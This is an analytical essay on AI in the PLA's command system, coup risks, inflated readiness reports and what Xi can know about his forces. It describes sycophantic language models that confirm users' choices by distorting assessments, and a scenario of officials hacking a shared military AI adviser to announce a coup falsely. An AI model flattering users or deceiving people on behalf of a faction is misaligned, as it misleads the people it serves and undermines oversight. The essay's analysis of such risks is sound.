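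Armies already restrict access to their best tools for good security reasons, and scarce hardware might limit access further. InternetUA reported in August 2026 that at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA had tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. An office that allocates chips in effect decides whose models are strongest.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario that closely fits the PLA. Most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officials with access to the best hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The message might persuade a hesitant brigade commander to join, as an announcement from a captured radio station might, especially if he knew every other brigade had received it.

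But good AI is hard to monopolize. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, and that more than twenty groups have trained models near the top of the cost range since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. DeepSeek and Qwen are free to download, so a theatre command or the state security ministry could run them without the plotters' permission. Commanders can also still reach each other by telephone. This objection is persuasive for a long struggle for power, in which rivals have time to catch up, but less so for a coup that lasts one night.

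### Operators who refuse

Davidson and colleagues describe people's reluctance to carry out illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Suppose Xi is sick and the officials around him send an order in his name to move armed drones to airfields near Beijing. The order passes through a relay station with two operators on duty, one of whom has heard that Xi is unconscious. That operator could hold the message, or report a fault and shut the station down.

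If, to use invented numbers, each operator has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal stops the message at that station, a station with two operators has a 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, chance of blocking the order. If the officials send the order by three separate routes with two operators each, at least one operator on every route has to refuse to block it, and the chance of that is 0.36³, or about 5 per cent. If one of the routes is fully automatic, the chance is zero.

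The same calculation applies to a genuine order from a healthy chairman. Spare routes and automatic relays make his orders more likely to get through in a war, so he has good reason to want them, but they also remove people who might have stopped an impostor.

The operators' power has other limits. If they can't read an order, they can judge it only by its sender and timing, and would have to block every message to be sure of blocking the right one. They can't send the drones anywhere else. An officer can also replace them, perhaps within the hour, though that delay may be enough to defeat an urgent order.

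### A planning system that favours one office

A slanted planning system would last longer than a refusal to follow orders, because it doesn't require anyone to disobey. Suppose a program combines two estimates of the chance that a blockade would succeed, 70 per cent from the Joint Staff Department and 40 per cent from the theatre command. Equal weights give a result of 55 per cent. Giving the department's estimate three times the weight raises the result to 62.5 per cent. If the program recommends any plan with at least a 60 per cent chance of success, the choice of weights determines whether the chairman sees a recommendation to go ahead.

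He would see a single figure on a screen. In most disagreements with the theatre, the department would get its way without having to argue, and its budget and reputation would probably grow over the years.

An engineer may have had a good reason for those weights, such as the department's better record in exercises. An honest preference and a planted one can look the same in the software. Managers in a civilian business could compare the forecasts with what happened, but the PLA hasn't fought a war in decades. It can only compare them with exercises and simulations, whose designers could also have built in their own preferences.

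It is also doubtful that the engineer gains control. If the department wrote the specification, he may only have built what it asked for, and the influence belongs mainly to the department. He has more influence if nobody else understands the weights or thinks to ask about them. The theatre's planners are the best safeguard, since they would eventually notice that their warnings never changed anything. They would then have to convince the chairman that the system was at fault and that they weren't just resentful at being overruled.

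### How well the replies hold up

Engineers and operators are much more dangerous as partners in a plot than as its leaders. They command no troops and could not hold Beijing for a day, but they don't need to if they work for someone who has troops, or who only needs the other side's orders to arrive late.

Competition among suppliers is also a real protection, and 1,560 contract winners can hardly all conspire. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent providers. But the protection is weaker than the number of suppliers implies. The Nanjing institute's contracts suggest that a few organizations integrate everyone's products, and suppliers that build on the same commercial model may share its faults.

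A defender of the present arrangement can add that the PLA's known tools mostly give advice, which an officer can ignore if he has the time and information to disagree.

The chairman can also have technical staff watched and replaced. *Chinese defense firms saw mixed results, corruption fallout in 2023* (Nouwens, 2024) describes enforced party loyalty as one of the main features of 2023 in China's defence industry. Purges have reached men as senior as Zhao Xiaozhe. But a party official who sits in on meetings can judge an engineer's attitude far more easily than his code. A replacement also has to learn the system, probably from his predecessor.

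Bounded autonomy weakens these replies, especially the claim that the tools only advise. Once a swarm is flying within preloaded limits, a wrong setting takes effect without anyone choosing to follow it. The point about troops is also weaker, because a person who can change the limits of eighty drones has something close to a command, whatever his rank. The reply about competition may hold up better if different companies make the drones, but a swarm needs common software to coordinate it, which again favours the supplier of that software. Xi could still replace the staff as easily as before, but he would find it harder to know when he needed to, since a bad setting might have no effect until a battle.

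### Checking whom a system obeys

A chairman without technical knowledge can't inspect a model himself, any more than he can inspect a missile engine. He would need testers who don't answer to the supplier or to the office that uses the system. Davidson and colleagues want such testers to examine the model, its training data and its training code. They also want security strong enough to keep out even the developer's senior executives. The chairman would need proof that the version in use is the one the testers approved, and a record of every later change, kept so that no single administrator could alter it. He should also have a way to give orders without the system, in case he stops trusting it.

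He could then set drills for it. An outside team might send a command system orders that carry an expired code, or that come from an office with no authority to give them, and see which ones it accepted. Running the same problem through two rival planning systems would also help, since a large difference between their results would at least show where to look.

This means the chairman has to trust the testers instead of the engineers. A second testing team helps if it works independently of the first. If each team has an independent 60 per cent chance of finding a given fault, at least one of them will find it 84 per cent of the time. But if both teams studied at the same military university and use the same AI model to search for faults, the second may find almost nothing that the first missed. Davidson and colleagues warn of a harder case, in which one developer is so far ahead that nobody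 else has the expertise to vet its work.

Good tests would also help a plotter. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably find out beforehand which systems would obey him. The chairman would have to guard the test results about as closely as the codes.

Testers also need a rule to test against. They can check that a command system accepts orders only from the chairman, but not that it accepts orders from the right person when he is unconscious, because China has published no rule on who that person is. Unless a secret rule exists, the engineer who configures the system has to leave that case undefined or choose someone.

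## What the chairman can know about his own forces

Even a healthy chairman knows his army mostly through reports. The case for a centralized chain assumes that he can see enough of his forces to notice a brigade moving without permission, while the case against it assumes that a few people near him know what is going on and can keep it from him. Both assumptions are weaker if brigades send false reports, because then nobody in Beijing has an accurate picture, including the officials who decide what Xi reads.

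### How a false report gets into the software

Suppose 70 of a brigade's 100 armoured vehicles work. If the commander reports 70, he may lose a promotion, or inspectors may ask what happened to the spare parts. He can avoid both by reporting 90, unless someone checks the vehicles.

Suppose an officer faces a penalty of 2 for admitting a problem and 10 for being caught lying about it. If the chance of being caught is *q*, lying carries an average penalty of 10*q*, so he does better to lie whenever *q* is below 20 per cent. A crackdown that doubles both penalties leaves this threshold unchanged, while one that triples only the penalty for admitting problems raises it to 60 per cent. Harsher punishment makes reports more honest only if it raises the penalty for lying by a larger proportion than the penalty for admitting problems.

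A Chinese officer cannot easily tell which kind of crackdown he is living through. CSIS counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who are missing or may have been purged. The published charges are too general for him to judge whether candour would have saved any of them.

The headquarters above the brigade have similar reasons to raise the figure before they pass it on. Engineers may then use the reports to train a program that estimates readiness from the age of a brigade's vehicles, its fuel use and its orders for parts. If the reports were on average 20 points too high, the estimates will be too. More data doesn't fix this, because exaggerations in the same direction don't cancel out over many brigades the way random mistakes do. The program can also harm honest officers, because a commander who truthfully reports 70 when the program estimates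 90 will look worse than commanders who exaggerate.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute warned in March 2025 that planning tools trained on censored intelligence could lead Beijing to overestimate its strength before a war over Taiwan. Lim connects the problem to the purges and argues that AI amplifies the distortion by giving it an appearance of automated certainty. Xi would find it harder to doubt a percentage calculated from thousands of records than a general who says that everything is ready. This is plausible, though there is no public example of a PLA program that failed in this way.

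A language model can also distort what the chairman hears by agreeing with him. Developers often train such models on people's ratings of their answers, and if people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. In June 2026 PLA Daily called this a severe threat to military decisions. According to Liu, the newspaper warned that flattering models could enclose users in "information cocoons" and confirm choices they had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. It named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas of risk. If a chairman asked such a model whether his army was ready, it could confirm his optimism and support it with figures that his officers had inflated.

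### Reports and sensors

Lim separates military AI systems that take in human reports, such as readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records, from those that learn mainly from sensors, such as systems for targeting, image recognition and tracking submarines. A Chinese officer who fears his superiors may distort a report, but his fear doesn't change a satellite image of an American destroyer.

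The report-fed systems need the documents that are most open to falsification. In their November 2026 report on the PLA's readiness, Jones and colleagues list ways corruption might weaken the army in wartime, including falsified training certifications, fabricated logistics and maintenance books, and falsified evaluation and proficiency reports. Software that chooses a brigade for an operation would draw on these records.

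Sensor-fed systems have other weaknesses. Jones and colleagues think the PLA could have serious trouble in wartime with targets it hasn't planned for. Ma (2026) reports in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* that their interviews with foreign observers suggest the PLA's air force hits stationary targets far better than moving ones. Bresnick found that some Chinese defence experts writing between 2020 and 2022 worried about high-end sensors and about how the army collects and manages its data. But engineers can work on these technical problems without accusing anyone of lying.

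A planning system combines data about the enemy with data about one's own forces. Suppose the software correctly locates ten enemy ships and recommends attacking with eight missile batteries, because maintenance records list all eight as ready. If only five can fire, the plan fails even though its data about the enemy was correct. That correct data may make the error harder to notice, because officers who have checked the ships' positions will be inclined to trust the rest of the plan.

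Software that looks for disloyal officers would also depend on both data from devices, such as phone locations, and records from other officers, such as evaluations, promotion files and lists of who recommended whom. A faction that controlled personnel work could fill those records with praise for its own members for years before anyone trained a program on them.

### What the army's newspaper leaves out

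The PLA knows that AI trained on bad data performs badly. Lim searched the PLA Daily corpus by keyword and found about 340 articles that link AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance. There were nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some describe specific dangers, such as a model trained on skewed data directing fire at secondary targets, or a model trained on a narrow set of examples scoring well in tests but performing badly elsewhere.

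Terms for false or concealed reporting also appear in 50 to 70 of the newspaper's articles a year. Lim found the term "data fabrication" (数据造假) six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. This increase doesn't establish that officers are fabricating more data, because the numbers are small and a campaign against fabrication would also produce more articles about it.

The leadership had started to pay more attention to the problem shortly before the jump. Lim points to the commission's disciplinary rules of late 2025, which name "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" as problems, along with failures to carry out the chairman responsibility system in full. The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025) notes that PLA Daily gave no full account of the revised rules but described one aim as "eradicating fake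 combat capabilities". In the example of the brigade commander, such rules raise the penalty for lying, which helps if he doesn't also expect to be punished heavily for telling the truth.

Lim searched with several combinations of terms and found no article that connects the fear created by purges to the data on which military AI depends. Well over a hundred articles discuss both AI and data integrity, but the matches concerned civilian statistical fraud, manipulation by an enemy or technical flaws in datasets.

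Lim offers two possible explanations for this silence. The weaker is that PLA professionals may see the connection but can't publish it, because they would have to write in the commission's own newspaper that the chairman's purges encourage officers to lie. The stronger is that they haven't recognized it. Lim says that open sources can't show which is right and that his argument doesn't need the stronger explanation.

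An article in PLA Daily from August 2026 gives some support to the weaker reading. It describes an exercise in which jamming cut off a People's Armed Police unit's communications in Zhejiang for nearly twenty minutes and the unit was defeated. The company commander, Li Hong, wrote down what had gone wrong and pinned the page to a public notice board. One of his soldiers said that in the past the unit would have handled most such failures internally rather than report them all upwards. Others feared that the list would lose the unit awards or make superiors think it incompetent. Another officer admitted that he had hesitated for a whole day over whether to record one of his own failures.

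The newspaper can print that officers hide failures because they fear their superiors' judgement, at least when the officers are junior and the stakes are awards. It can also print that AI needs good data. Since it discusses both points openly, a taboo on criticizing the purges explains its failure to connect them better than ignorance does, though one article can't prove this.

Lim argues that even the weaker reading is serious, because an army can't debate a problem or circulate a remedy in a newspaper where nobody may name the problem. This goes a little too far if it means the PLA can't address the problem at all. Officers could discuss it in classified papers, and a test team could quietly compare maintenance books with the vehicles. But secrecy would exclude many of the companies and universities that build the software, so they would keep treating the records as correct.

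### Whether the purges make it worse

False reporting predates the current purges. *China's army infiltrated by 'peace disease' after years without a war* described an earlier effort by anti-corruption inspectors to root out falsified training data. If officers falsify maintenance records to hide stolen money, removing corrupt officers should make the records more accurate, but a purge makes them less accurate if officers falsify them out of fear. Both motives are probably present, and no public figures show which is stronger.

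Analysts also disagree about what kind of command the purges will leave behind. Wuthnow (2026), in *The Danger in the Middle*, expects the army to be less able to plan and fight a war for a year or two, because 29 of the 43 purged generals and admirals on the Pentagon's list were senior operational commanders. He then expects a better-educated generation with more experience of joint operations to take over. His example is Yang Zhibin, an air force officer who took command of the Eastern Theatre in December 2025 after serving as a deputy commander in three theatres. Wuthnow considers the late 2020s and early 2030s the most dangerous period, because Xi will then have capable commanders who lack the standing to argue with him.

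*The Mountaintop Mirage* (Nye 2026) disputes that forecast. Nye, the pseudonym of a Jamestown Foundation fellow, thinks the PLA's formal procedures work so poorly that officers need personal networks to get anything done. In the 1979 war with Vietnam, Zhang Youxia, then a company commander, asked for a battalion, four times the size of his unit, to go around a fortified hill. He got it, and the attack worked. His father had just retired as head of the army's logistics department. Nye argues that Zhang had real ability but also needed his connections to show it.

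After Zhang's fall, Nye expects generals to cut ties that Xi might see as a clique. Isolated from each other, they would take little initiative and stop passing on honest assessments, so Xi would make decisions using information "divorced from reality". Nye argues that command has already suffered, citing exercises around Taiwan that took 12 to 19 days to go from political directive to deployment in 2025, up from three or four days in 2024. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six.

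These figures are suggestive, but political leaders also choose when to hold an exercise, so a slower start could reflect diplomacy as well as officers' fear. Nye's account of honest networks is also too generous, because a patron can protect a subordinate who steals as well as one who tells the truth. Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou had excellent networks, yet in their time Hu Jintao knew and controlled less than Xi does.

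Pierce (2026), in *The Inevitability of Chinese Military Purges*, doubts that the purges will end. He argues that the political system keeps producing reasons for them, because nearly every senior officer has taken part in some corruption, leaders need scapegoats for failures, and a dictator has most to fear from the people closest to him. He expects officers to avoid visible failure, which may lead to more scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports. In March 2026 he also predicted that official charges would stay formulaic and that vacancies would last longer. The September announcement about Zhang and Liu Zhenli and the October plenum fit both predictions, but they are weak confirmation because the party has long used formulaic charges and a merely cautious leader would also leave seats empty.

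Jones and colleagues are closer to Pierce and Nye on the quality of command. As Ma summarizes their report, the purges have removed experienced officers and left weaker commanders who show less initiative and depend more on central decisions. Exercises are often scripted or too easy, some training is falsified, and one mistake can end a career. Chinese studies have described heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style". Jones and colleagues also consider it unclear whether the replacements are good at fighting or were chosen for their loyalty. The foreigners they interviewed have watched Chinese ships and aircraft at close range, so they are good witnesses to how crews behave, but they haven't seen what those crews' commanders write to Beijing.

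The three analysts disagree mostly about how competent the next generals will be, and are fairly close on what Xi will hear from them. Wuthnow, the most optimistic about the new commanders' skill, still thinks they might be too confident to see the risks of a war or too intimidated to report them. He therefore advises foreign leaders to warn Xi in person. If he is right, Xi could still be badly informed even if the army becomes more professional.

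### How false reports affect a plot

A general who plans to move troops against the chairman has to hide the preparations, which is easier in an army where many reports are false. Suppose 30 of 100 brigades log training they never held, to improve their figures. Another brigade, under the general's command, logs an exercise while it prepares to move on a city. A program that compares the logs with fuel deliveries might flag all 31 brigades, but inspectors used to padded training records could easily treat the general's brigade as one more case of padding and only reprimand him.

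False information can also lead a chairman to remove officers who are loyal to him, such as the honest commander with 70 working vehicles or a general whose rivals supply the evidence against him. After the crackdown of June 1989, Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing led a faction that worked to purge or sideline generals who had at first opposed using the army, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*. The faction later came under suspicion itself, and Deng removed Yang Baibing in 1992.

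Nye thinks something similar happened recently. In his account, Miao Hua used his control over nominations to build a faction inside the system that was supposed to check officers' loyalty. Zhang Youxia then used his remaining influence against Miao's group, and Xi probably let him. Miao and He Weidong fell, and Xi later removed Zhang as too powerful. Nye infers this from the order of events, and Wuthnow's study of the purged officers' careers gives less weight to factions. If Nye is right, Xi's purges have also served generals who wanted to get rid of each other.

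A chairman who stops believing ordinary reports will rely more on the few people he still trusts. The CMC General Office already chooses much of what Xi reads, and its summaries become more valuable as other reports become less reliable. An aide could then do great harm with a single sentence, such as a warning that a certain theatre commander has been exaggerating. The warning would probably be true in an army where exaggeration is widespread, but Xi would have trouble checking it.

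The people around the chairman have the same problem. An aide who wants to help a faction seize Beijing needs to know which brigades can move overnight, but he would be relying on the same inflated reports. He might count on five brigades and find that two have no fuel. Officers who have learned to doubt what they read may also doubt a message saying that the rest of the army has joined the faction. False reporting therefore helps a group that wants to hide something or block an order more than one that has to coordinate a sudden seizure of power. A theatre command can ignore an order and report it as carried out without coordinating with anyone outside the command.

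### Ways to catch a false report

In the example of the brigade commander, he does better by reporting honestly if a false report has at least a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Inspectors who could always spot a false figure would have to check one report in five, chosen at random. If fear of the purge had tripled what he stood to lose by reporting bad news, they would have to check three in five.

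Sensors could do much of the counting. Records of an engine's running hours or a pump's fuel deliveries make it hard to claim that a broken vehicle took part in an exercise. In November 2026 PLA Daily praised a brigade of the 78th Group Army for using technical tools to record and analyse training data, find the causes of its weaknesses and plan extra training for them. The newspaper presents the brigade as a model, so the practice may not be common. The brigade also collected the data about itself, so to check it Beijing would need to receive the readings before the brigade's officers could edit them.

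The chairman can also learn about his forces through inspectors. Several years ago Xi signed the PLA's first regulation on supervising military training, which set out how to identify malpractice, according to South China Morning Post's *China's military tackles combat readiness with new regulation*. In July 2026, under a headline about moving away from inspecting paper records, PLA Daily described inspectors who watched an engineering exercise by a brigade of the 80th Group Army and pointed out its faults on the spot. Faking an exercise in front of an inspector is much harder than faking a certificate, though a brigade that knows the inspector is coming can rehearse.

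The discipline system has its own staff and reporting line. 王 and 章 (2026) report in *全军纪检监察队伍实务培训第11期基本班结业* that it trained 100 people in Xi'an in September 2026, including new heads of discipline bureaus at corps level and above. The course concentrated on corruption, including its newer and better-hidden forms. An inspector with that training might well notice that a unit had sold its spare parts, but would be less likely to notice that its crews couldn't shoot.

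All these channels depend on military personnel. Wuthnow contrasts Xi with Stalin, who used the security police to purge the Red Army, and notes that the PLA's commissars, auditors and inspectors are part of the army they supervise. Wuthnow also found that the purges have reached several of these watchdogs. Two channels are a good check on each other only if the same general can't influence both.

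Xi knows something about the PLA's general weaknesses. Before the current purges, Blasko (2019), a retired American army officer, told a US congressional commission that official Chinese media carried a large body of criticism of the PLA's ability to fight and command. The criticism had grown in scope and frequency under Xi, and Blasko concluded that senior leaders recognized significant shortcomings. But a leader can know that many brigades exaggerate without knowing which ones, and he needs that information to stop a plot or choose units for a war.

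The other remedy is to make it less risky to tell the truth. In Zhejiang, the armed police unit adopted Li Hong's list of defeats throughout its ranks. Three months later the board listed 48 failures, and the unit had crossed off 35 of them as corrected. Training inspectors are supposed to confirm each correction in a monthly check. In August 2026 PLA Daily also described an unannounced inspection of a company in the Information Support Force. The soldiers worried afterward because nobody had criticized them. In the article's headline, the newspaper urged inspectors to give guidance as well as supervision.

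These reforms make it easier to admit a jammed radio or a neglected engine. They may also lead units to inflate the number of problems they solve, since a unit could list easy ones just to cross them off. They do little to help a general report that one of Xi's own plans won't work, because he would be criticizing the chairman rather than himself.

Whose orders commanders follow matters most in a struggle over the army. Xi can learn from fuel records that a brigade's tanks have moved, but even with an honest count of its vehicles he can't learn whose orders its commander would follow if Xi were ill. For that, he has to rely on what officers write about one another.
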